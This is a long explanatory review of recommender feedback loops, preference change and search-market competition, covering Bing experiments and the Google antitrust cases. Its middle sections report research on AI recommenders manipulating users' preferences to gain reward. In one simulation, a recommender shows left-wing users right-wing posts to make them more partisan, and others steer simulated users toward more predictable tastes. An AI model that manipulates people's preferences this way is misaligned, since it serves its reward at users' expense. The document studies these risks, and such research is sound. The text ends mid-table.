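Engineers can weaken the feedback loop by showing some items at random, as Pandey and others proposed for search engines. This practice, called exploration, also provides the random variation needed to separate the system's influence from users' own interests.

Exploration does not always keep interests from running to extremes. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, adding a little randomness to the recommender that knew the user's interests made the problem worse, because the recommender found items whose appeal could grow even faster. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the growth. Adding new items worked better. When the number of items grew in proportion to time, random choice and both learning methods stopped pushing interests to extremes, but the two recommenders with perfect knowledge did not. The idea is that a system with enough new items never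 has to show any one of them very often.

The other correction is to weight clicks by the chance that people saw the item, which statisticians call its propensity. Suppose song A appears near the top of a page and song B further down:

| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who click on it | 24% | 12% |
| Visitors who see it | 80% | 30% |
| Clicks per visitor who sees it | 0.24/0.80 = 0.30 | 0.12/0.30 = 0.40 |

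Item A gets twice as many clicks as item B, but B is more appealing to the people who see it. A system that counts clicks ranks A first, while one that weights clicks to correct for how often each item is seen ranks B first.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the chance that each item is seen. If 45% of visitors actually see B, its figure falls to about 0.27 and A should have stayed on top. Randomly swapping items' positions is a good way to estimate these chances. The method also assumes that people who see an item judge it on its merits, which the eye-tracking studies of Google's users call into doubt. If only 1% of people see an item, each click on it counts as 100, so a few accidental clicks can send it to the top. If nobody sees an item, it has no clicks to weight, and only exploration can help.

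In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make their simulated users less alike while serving them better. They also warned about testing new recommenders on data from old ones. MovieLens, a film website whose public data many researchers use, recommends films by collaborative filtering, so new systems that work the same way will probably score well on its data.

Weighting corrects for which items people had a chance to see, but not for how seeing them changed people's interests. In the jazz example, the listener sees every recommendation, so the weight is 1 and the corrected figure for interest is still 2.

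### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a small change to a feed may have altered what the recommender learned. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed.

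Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the control group received a reminder. The treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign, total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

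They attribute this to "forced exploration". In their account, the recommender had shown some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing clicks, and the recommender changed these people's feeds after the campaign ended. Kinds of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content took up a larger share of treated users' feeds, while videos about cars and farming took up a smaller share. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign did not directly affect, stayed the same. If the reminders had simply made people fonder of the platform, live-stream viewing should probably have risen too.

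Because the platform assigned users at random, the rise in viewing is well established, but the explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues did not observe the recommender's internal estimates, so they used the videos it showed to infer what it had learned. Celebrity videos' share of the feed rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06%, proportionally less than that of games or astrology videos. Their theory also predicts that feeds should change most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that treated users watched more at night, when the platform shows different videos because it takes the time of day into account.

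Luo and colleagues also estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. This percentage is too high, because it compares their increase with the average for the whole sample, about a third of whom never opened the app at night. People who received a late-night reminder must already have used the app at night more than that average. The main comparison, however, may understate the effect, because the recommender learns from all its users together and the control group's feeds may have changed as well.

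Under Perdomo and colleagues' convergence condition, a system has a single stable point and returns to it after a temporary disturbance. In their forced-exploration account, Luo and colleagues instead assume that updating carries a penalty, so a recommender may keep a mistaken estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, and a brief disturbance can permanently move the system to a different stable point. After eight weeks, about a quarter of the initial rise in late-night use remained, which fits either a slow return to the old state or a smaller permanent change.

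## Whether recommenders change what people want, from 2019

The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform raised late-night viewing by accident. A more worrying possibility is that a recommender raises viewing by changing what people want, because its training rewards that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued this in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about controlling artificial intelligence. He wrote that, for a system designed to maximise clicks, a better solution than showing people what they like is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". According to Russell, people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage and calls it a "pretty bold and surprising claim".

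*Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) summarises Russell's wider argument that designers can never list and correctly weigh everything they care about, so a machine that maximises a fixed reward will end up doing things they did not want. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes another passage, in which Russell wrote that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", and that this environment is the user's mind.

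A recommender has an incentive to change its users if doing so would raise its reward. The argument also depends on whether real recommenders do change people's tastes, but most of the formal work addresses only the incentive.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose a video site can show Maya cooking videos, which she clicks on 50% of the time, or true-crime videos, which she clicks on 20% of the time. After five true-crime videos, she comes to like them and clicks on them 80% of the time.

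| Videos shown | Expected clicks, cooking only | Expected clicks, true crime only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 15 | 21 |

A system that predicts only the next click compares 50% with 20% and chooses cooking every time. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. If that total covers more than the next ten videos, the system chooses true crime. It doesn't need to be given any information about taste, because Maya's changing taste affects how many clicks it gets.

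A next-click system can still change people, as the jazz service may have done, but its training does not reward it for doing so. Russell's argument therefore depends on how companies train their recommenders. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that recommenders had traditionally aimed at users' current desires, but that training them for long-term engagement was a growing trend, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. Russell's argument fits these newer systems much better than the older ones.

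In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved a more general version of the true-crime example. In their simplified world, a system can change a person's preferences once and permanently. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. For Maya, these averages are 0.8 and 0.5 clicks per video.

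However, planning over a shorter horizon does not reliably solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, and a system that optimizes only for immediate clicks can't account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Training on simulated users

A system can also behave as though it planned ahead when its designers meant it not to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game. At each step, a program either keeps half a point or gives it up to gain a full point at the next step. A program that learns only from its current score should always keep the half point, and with basic training the programs nearly always did.

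Krueger and colleagues then trained many programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs now often gave up the half point. A program that had given it up one step earlier scored higher when the programs were compared, so the selection favoured it. Q-learning, a standard learning method, sometimes failed the test even without selection.

They repeated the comparison with a news recommender and simulated readers. Selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made the readers' interests change faster and further. The simulation assumed that reading about a topic always increased a reader's interest in it, so the experiment shows only that the training method can speed up such changes. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier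 actions. This worked in the simple games but not with the news recommender. By the same logic, a company that tests several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement may be selecting for influence over users without knowing it, although Krueger and colleagues did not study this.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, precisely defined the behaviour Russell feared. They compare a recommender with the same system trained in a hypothetical world where recommendations don't affect preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations, the real system exploits "user tampering".

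They then trained a program on five simulated users, two on the left, two on the right and one in the centre. Each user received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The most left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the other side makes people keener on their own, up to a click rate of 75%. With left-wing users the program settled on a strategy in three stages:

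1. For the first quarter of the recommendations, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's politics.
2. For the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts. The user rarely clicked on these, but they made the user more partisan.
3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often.

The program did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist alone, since nothing it showed could change the centrist's preferences. But a crude alternative, which chose sources at random for the first third and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further reason for concern, because training kept producing tampering when a safer strategy was available. It also means tampering gained the program very little, even in a world they had designed to make it possible.

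In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to check for such effects before releasing a recommender. A model learns how people's preferences change from records of what they were offered and what they chose, then predicts how those preferences would change under the new system. The researchers judge the result by how much people would have valued the same items with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The second standard is meant to approximate life without a recommender, though random recommendations also influence people.

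The test again used simulated users, who tended to adopt whatever preferences were easiest to satisfy. Some preferences also made users more predictable, which created an incentive for the recommender to steer them toward those preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
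| Long-term | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by greatly changing what users wanted. The penalised version was trained on all three measures, so its good scores on the last two are unsurprising. Its drop in engagement of about 30% is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, but a company might disagree. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

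### Which preferences should count?

Penalising changes in preferences assumes that somebody can say which changes are bad. The 2024 paper shows how hard this is. In its example, Alice asks a digital assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, especially if it helped change her mind.

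Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules using small invented examples, with no real or simulated user data. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one loses the system 100 points by his current judgement, and each later one earns 100 points by his new judgement. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that follows his original wish will make him a poet and leave him miserable.

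| Whose preferences the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Prevents people from changing their minds, and fails Derek |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot help the person to improve on them |
| The person's at each moment, without altering how they develop | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
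| The person's at the next step only | Permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must prefer the system to no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The examples show that every rule fails in some cases, but not that any rule fails often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

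### Ratings that follow the prediction

Experiments with real people began long before Russell's book and tested a more modest claim. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) found that showing people a predicted rating moved their own ratings towards it, whether or not the prediction was accurate. Participants could, however, tell when a system was manipulating its predictions. The researchers were partly concerned about the feedback loop, since opinions influenced by a recommender may be less useful for making recommendations to others.

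Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The rating the system displayed acted as an anchor, pulling people's own ratings towards it. A follow-up, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that showing the system's rating as a graphic rather than a number weakened the effect, but no design removed it. The effect also depended partly on whether the system's rating and people's own ratings used the same scale.

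This suggests that some of the effect comes from how people turn an impression into a number. A viewer who would have given a comedy three stars may give it four after seeing a prediction of four and a half, without having enjoyed it more. Even if the prediction made the programme more enjoyable, these experiments do not show that the viewer would choose more comedies a month later.

### Learning about films

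A recommendation can also change what people choose by changing their beliefs about an option, without changing their tastes. If a site predicts that someone who loves slow family dramas will like an Iranian film she had never considered, she may watch it because she now expects to enjoy it.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three equal groups, matched by predicted rating:

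1. The site neither recommended the control films nor asked about them.
2. It asked users what they expected to think of some of the second group, showing only the title and poster. This drew attention to the films without recommending them.
3. It asked about some of the third group in the same way, and could also recommend them on its home page.

The main analysis covers 1,006 people over about six months in 2021. Among films in similar positions in the ranking, people watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of those the survey could ask about, and 3.2% of those the site could also recommend. Drawing attention to a film accounted for a tenth of the total increase. When the researchers counted every new rating as a viewing, that share was nearly half, but the survey may have prompted people to rate films they had seen years before.

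There is weaker evidence that the rest of the effect comes from changes in beliefs. On average, recommendations did not make people more certain about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. They did both for people who had been very unsure, but even among the least certain, the expected rating moved by only roughly a twentieth of a star. Based on the relationship between expectations and viewing in the same data, changes of this size would raise viewing by only about 0.1 percentage points. The surveys probably missed the largest changes, though, because people were no longer surveyed about a film once they had watched it. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that they opened a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%.

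*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the study, again concludes that information matters more than attention, particularly for less experienced consumers. The experiment did not test whether participants' taste in films changed. They had all rated more than 100 films on the site, so their tastes may have been unusually settled.

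### Liking something, then tiring of it

Prolonged exposure to a style of music or film might strengthen a person's taste for it or wear it out. Samsun Knight, a marketing professor at the University of Toronto, combined both effects in a 2026 mathematical model, described in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026). In the model, people enjoy a style more as they become familiar with it, up to a peak, and then less. A recommender that optimises for immediate engagement drops unfamiliar styles before people have learned to like them and keeps offering old favourites after people have begun to tire of them. The feedback loop then makes the favourites look like the right choice.

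In Knight's simulations, a moderate amount of prediction error sometimes left people better off because it introduced variety, but too much left them worse off. This is theory, and Knight did not analyse any company's subscribers. But researchers could test the model's prediction that short-term recommenders bore people sooner than human editors do.

In this model, the trouble comes from a system that ignores how tastes change, and planning further ahead would help, which is the reverse of Russell's worry. The two arguments are compatible, because a system that can help a listener through the first difficult hours of free jazz could also give Maya a taste for true crime.

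### How to measure a taste

Clicks are weak evidence of taste because they depend on what is offered. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that someone may finish a video because it is enjoyable, because it is frightening, or to check whether it is true. Users can rate their enjoyment directly, but seeing a predicted rating can change the rating they give. Even the choices people later make without the recommender can change for reasons other than taste. For example, someone who has listened to a jazz playlist for a year knows the names of more jazz musicians, and may search for them simply because they come to mind.

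Separating these possibilities would take a long experiment. A music service could give a random group of listeners more jazz for six months, then treat both groups alike. Some months later, researchers could play both groups unfamiliar recordings, without names or predicted ratings, and let them choose what to hear next. If the first group still chose more jazz, its taste would probably have changed. None of the experiments on ratings or films did this. The trials of political feeds came closer in that they measured attitudes rather than clicks, but most surveyed people during the experiment or soon after it ended.

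Data on what people expect to like would help separate changes in taste from changes in knowledge. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked users to predict their ratings of films they had not seen. Its operator, GroupLens (2024), published the answers with the recommendations users received and their later ratings. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) argues that researchers need such beliefs to understand how recommendations affect choices. If people who see more westerns start expecting to like them more but rate them no higher after watching, their beliefs have changed. If their ratings rise too, their taste may have changed, provided the later westerns are no better than the earlier ones.

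Such tests assume that a taste exists before anyone measures it. The anchoring experiments suggest that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. They may have no settled opinion for a recommender to distort when they have just seen a film and barely thought about it.

### Doesn't all culture shape taste?

Parents, teachers, radio stations and friends all change what people like, and few adults would want to have kept the tastes they were born with. If that influence is acceptable, it is not obvious why a recommender should be held to a higher standard. Carroll and colleagues add that the whole purpose of some systems, such as software for education or therapy, is to influence people. They also note that the influence on Bob can look desirable if the same numbers describe a different story. Suppose Bob dreads piano practice but would love it once he could play. Most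 people would be glad that somebody had persuaded him to start.

One reply appeals to consent. People who enrol on a wine course have asked for their taste to change, unlike people who open a video app to pass ten minutes. But people cannot fully consent in advance to becoming someone with different views, and children never consented to most of what shaped them.

Another reply concerns intent. Software has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition substitutes a test of whether the system would recommend the same thing if its recommendations could not change anybody. A radio station that plays what its listeners like passes this test, as does a next-click recommender that changes people by accident. A piano teacher fails it, because scales are worth assigning only for their effect on the pupil. The difference between the teacher and the program that showed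 right-wing posts to left-wing users is whose purpose the change serves.

Reversibility also matters. A taste that fades when the recommendations stop does the person less harm than one that lasts, and people who can easily go back can correct a mistake. But reversibility is not enough to judge a change by. Learning to read is good for people even though it is practically irreversible, while Bob the conspiracy theorist could leave at any time but does not want to.

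None of these tests is enough on its own. Together they identify a fairly clear bad case, in which a company changes people who did not ask to be changed, because the change makes them more profitable, and they would find the change hard to undo. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can produce the first two conditions, but they provide little evidence about the third, which depends on how real people's tastes respond.

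### Telling the system what to show

A platform could rely less on behaviour by asking people what they want. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, which a language model then interprets. According to Trattner, who studies news recommenders, Meta says recommendations can change within the same session but that the system combines these descriptions with its existing signals. Instagram offers topic controls, and TikTok lets users adjust topics and filter keywords.

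Little independent evidence shows whether such requests outweigh past behaviour, but the companies' own descriptions suggest they often do not. TikTok says its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely. After a reset, Instagram starts personalising again from what the user does next. Salvador reports that, according to Netflix, recent viewing gradually outweighs the preferences people give when they create a profile.

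A user's request can fade as the system records more clicks. Suppose a system treats "fewer disaster videos" as equivalent to 20 clicks and averages it with the user's behaviour. The request makes up half of the evidence after 20 more clicks and a tenth after 180. A user who slows down to look at a few disaster videos could undo the request without noticing.

Trattner argues that when users explicitly pause or remove something, their choice should stay in force for a stated period unless they deliberately change it, while a milder request to see less of something could remain adjustable. This would also be a reasonable compromise for Alice, whose request for healthy food would bind the assistant for perhaps a month, but not for life. European law does not yet require platforms to make such choices last. The Digital Services Act requires them to explain the main factors in their recommendations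 and any ways users can influence them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

Researchers could test the existing controls with automated accounts like those that replayed people's viewing on YouTube. Half the accounts would ask for fewer disaster videos and half would not, and then all would watch the same videos. The number of weeks until the two groups' feeds looked alike again would show how long a request affects recommendations before viewing behaviour outweighs it.

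## Winner-take-all markets and the competition cases, from 2020

People who dislike how a service treats their requests can leave if there is an alternative. Dyson's essay implied that there might not be one, because a social network that has become the social graph has also won the market. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, so web search looks like an even better example. But at least five more ordinary causes can concentrate a market, and none depends on Dyson's claim.

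| Cause | Why the leader stays ahead | What would help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Network effect | People want to be where other people are | Links between services, or people joining both |
| Data feedback effect | Data from more users improve the service | Access to the leader's data |
| Economies of scale | The leader spreads fixed costs over more users | Access to costly parts, such as the index |
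| Defaults and habit | People keep what came with the device | A reason to try something else |
| Exclusionary conduct | Contracts or rankings keep rivals away from users | A ban on the conduct |

The causes can reinforce each other. A default brings in users, for instance, and their searches supply data.

### How an early lead can become permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, is the classic account of how one product can take a whole market. Suppose two messaging apps, A and B, compete for newcomers, who each choose one app and keep it. Half prefer A's design and half prefer B's, and each newcomer values their preferred design as much as 10 extra users. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once either app leads by 11 users, every later newcomer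 joins it, even those who prefer the other app's design. This always happens eventually, after 121 newcomers on average.

One app ends up with the whole market, unlike in the proportional urn model of hit songs, where both songs kept a share. But both apps survive if people care only about the first eight contacts they find on an app, because other users can then never outweigh a preference worth 10. Both can also survive if people install both.

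Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, estimated how much of a social network's value comes from a user's own connections. They asked 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X how much they would have to be paid to give up a site for a month, and asked them to rank some of their connections. The survey was designed to reward honest answers, and some participants could receive real payments. The average value ranged from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. Connections accounted for 8.1% of the value of X and 23.7% of the value of Facebook, or about $6 and $24 a month.

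These shares leave out part of the network effect because posts by strangers also come from other users, an omission that matters especially on X. Even so, the figures suggest that people who left Facebook would lose much more than access to their friends, and that a rival could compete to provide the rest without copying users' networks of friends.

Aral and colleagues also found that people valued a connection more if they had the same connection on another site. They take this as a sign that the sites complement each other, but people may instead connect on several sites with the friends they already value most. Either way, the same person can belong to more than one network, which is a problem for the idea that a single company's network is the social graph.

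### When data keep a leader ahead

A data feedback effect can look like a network effect but may be much weaker. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020; final version 2023) models two firms that compete on price and improve their products by learning from customers. In the model, a product's value is its worth without any data, plus an amount that depends on how many customers the firm has served.

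Much depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose two search engines are equally good without data, but the leader has recorded nine searches for every one at its rival:

- If results stop improving after a million searches and both have passed that number, the leader has no advantage.
- If each tenfold increase in data improves the results by the same amount, the leader is ahead by almost one such step. The gap stays the same if both audiences double.
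- If results improve in proportion to the data, the gap doubles when both audiences double.

It also matters whether one customer's data help other customers. Every driver who uses a traffic map improves it for all drivers. A smart thermostat that learns when one household gets up is no better for the household next door, though the first household loses the benefit of that learning if it switches brands. In the model, learning across customers gives the winning firm a growing lead over its rival with all customers, while learning about individual customers gives each of them a growing reason to stay but creates no network effect.

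Search engines learn both from each user's habits and from their other users. Hagiu and Wright argue that Google therefore probably benefits from a true network effect, even though its users can switch to Bing for free. People who expect a search engine to learn their habits have a reason to choose the one they expect others to use, because it will improve faster. If everyone expects the others to choose Google, Google can win for that reason alone, whether or not it is the better choice for users as a group.

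Hagiu and Wright found that an entrant with less data can still win customers from the leader by charging less at first, if it can eventually get more out of its data. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the economics consultancy Oxera, they conclude that data-based network effects are usually weaker than the standard kind and less likely to lock people in. They also warn that forcing leaders to share their data can leave customers worse off, even though it helps rivals, because a firm that expects to lose its advantage later has less reason to offer customers good terms now.

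### How much better would Bing be with Google's data?

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues measured both links in the data feedback effect: how more data affects the quality of search results, and how that quality affects the number of users.

For the first link, they used a year of Bing's records for 43,991 queries that the search engine had not received in the previous year. They followed how often people clicked on the top result as Bing gathered data about each query. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the people who search for a news story on the first day may click more than those who look it up a month later. They therefore counted only changes in clicking that came from changes in the top result. Their estimates fit the curve

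r = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where r is the click-through rate, n is the number of earlier searches for the query, α is the rate at the start and β sets the size of the gains. If θ is 1, the curve is a logarithm, so every doubling of the data adds the same amount. The estimate for θ was 0.95. With β at 0.0056, each doubling adds roughly half a percentage point.

Allcott et al. estimate that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data. This estimate is speculative because it comes from new queries, few of which ever become very common. But earlier studies found gains in a similar range. He et al. found a gain of about 2 percentage points as a query went from 300 to 1,900 searches, compared with 1.5 on Allcott et al.'s curve. Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between 1 and 5,000 searches, compared with 6.1 on the curve.

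A small average gain can hide larger gains for rare queries, and more than 38% of Bing searches were for queries that it received fewer than 100 times in a year. The estimate also applies to Bing, which is already large. On a logarithmic curve, a company with a thousandth of Google's data would gain about three times as much from access to Google's data as a company with a tenth. Position bias also makes clicks an imperfect measure of quality.

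### Paying people to try Bing

The second link was part of a field experiment on why people use Google. In the spring of 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans who searched on desktop or laptop computers and installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom mainly used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups that included these:

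1. The "active choice" group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default and received help with setting it.
2. The "default change" group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody then reminded them to switch back.
3. The "switch bonus" group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to make an active choice.

Only about 1% of the first group chose Bing, so getting people to choose does little by itself. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Among those paid $10 to switch for two weeks, a third then chose to keep it. In an exit survey of people who stayed with Bing after the two weeks, 66% said it was better than they expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

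The default change group shows the effect of inattention. Its members had agreed to use Bing for only two days, but after four weeks Bing still had about 40% of their searches, compared with 22% in the switch bonus group. Of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, and that for the others the effort of switching is equivalent to a cost of less than a cent. Google's claim that competition is "only a click away" is therefore accurate about the effort, but it doesn't account for users who never consider switching.

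To test the second link, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page for some people in the switch bonus group. This cut the click-through rate for the top result by about 15 percentage points, nearly 12 times the gain Bing could expect from Google's data. People noticed the results were worse and rated them lower. But Bing's later share of searches fell by only an estimated 3.4 points, and the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no fall or a fall of 9 points. The estimated fall may be small partly because Google users already expected Bing's results to be almost that bad.

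Allcott and colleagues then used a model based on these findings to predict what different policies would do to the American desktop market:

| Change | Bing's share | Benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | $0 |
| Bing gets Google's click and query data | 11% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 12% | $0.07 |
| Everyone knows how good both are | 20% | $0.32 |
| Everyone also pays attention and can switch freely | 24% | $5.92 |
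| Bing is the default in all browsers | 50% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 26% | $0.06 |

Google keeps about three quarters of the market even when everyone is informed and attentive. Most people in this sample prefer it, some strongly. Defaults matter mainly because they keep Google's users from finding out they might like Bing. The data feedback effect adds very little to Google's share in these predictions, because the links from more data to better results and from better results to more users are both weak.

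The experiment covered neither phones nor start-ups, and the participants were people who take paid surveys. Two weeks may also be too short for a search engine to lose its reputation. Three of the researchers were former employees of Microsoft Research, a fourth had consulted for Google in lawsuits, and Bing supplied the search records. None of this explains why so few people chose Bing before trying it, a result other researchers had also found when the EU required choice screens on Android phones.

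### United States v. Google

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and the court later combined the case with a similar one brought by other states. On 5 August 2024, the court ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised two markets, general search services and the text advertisements that appear with search results (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, 2024). It found that Google had done this through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers. Google was spending about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine.

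The court treated clicks and queries as an important source of quality. According to a summary by the legal publisher JD Supra, the court said the data feedback effect also brings in money, because a larger audience attracts advertisers and the search engine can spend their payments on getting more users. The contracts kept rivals from benefiting from this cycle.

Allcott and colleagues' small estimate doesn't directly contradict the court. They measured how additional searches for a query changed its top result on Bing, while the court considered every use of user data, and its evidence included phones. But they do differ on how much a rival would gain from data alone. If Allcott and colleagues are right, the money and the contracts matter more than user data.

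The court announced its remedies on 2 September 2025. It banned exclusive contracts but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to provide for a later sale of Android, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains. Google may still pay to be the default. It must also share some of its data:

- Google must supply parts of its search index and some records that connect queries and results with what users did, according to FGS Global's *Antitrust Alert Judge's Remedies Decision in Google Search*. It must also offer rivals its search results and search advertisements on ordinary commercial terms.
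- It can keep its advertising data to itself and charge the marginal cost of what it shares, Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* adds.
- Only "qualified competitors" can receive the data. Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* describes these as approved companies that can show they will use it to compete with Google in search or AI.

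The remedies last six years, and a technical committee monitors compliance. Settling the details took another three months and resulted in a 95-page opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, worried that the court had cut the government's data-sharing proposals so far that they might no longer work. No search engine can operate without an index, and Google's appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's. The size of the index raises a concern about economies of scale rather than user data, because a rival with excellent software and millions of clicks still could not return a page it had never crawled.

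In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that the court found that Google broke the law and then let it keep its competitive weapons. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. But Vaheesan agrees that Google first won the market with a better product. The contracts can explain why its lead lasted, but not how it began. In September 2026, a judge in a separate case about advertising technology also declined to break up the company.

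Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the federal government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states want a ban on all payments for default placement, arguing that Google can otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's defence that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They also disagree about compliance, and Google has told the trial court that the authorities are demanding more than the court ordered.

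Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that the remedies will change little unless they lead people to try other search engines. Ending exclusive contracts might do so if phone makers offer different defaults on different devices. But a ban on payments could hurt users a lot if it simply made Bing the default for people who strongly prefer Google and never change their settings.

### Europe's rules on ranking and data

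The European cases concern a different use of a strong position. In the Google Shopping case, the company used its search ranking to gain an advantage in another market, price comparison. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for putting its own service at the top of its search results while its algorithms pushed rivals down, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. Position bias made this advantage possible, as the browser-extension experiment on Google's results later confirmed.

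The Digital Markets Act, an EU law from 2022, sets rules for the largest platforms in advance, so the European Commission does not have to prove harm to competition each time. One rule bans platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than those of others. On 23 July 2026, nine years after the original fine, the *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) found that Google Search was breaking this rule with its shopping, flight, train and accommodation services.

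Another rule requires large search engines to share data with competitors. On 16 July 2026, the Commission set out what Google must do to comply. Google must start sharing anonymised search data by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that the recipients will include AI chatbots as well as search engines.

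| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the duty | Google broke competition law | Google is one of the largest platforms |
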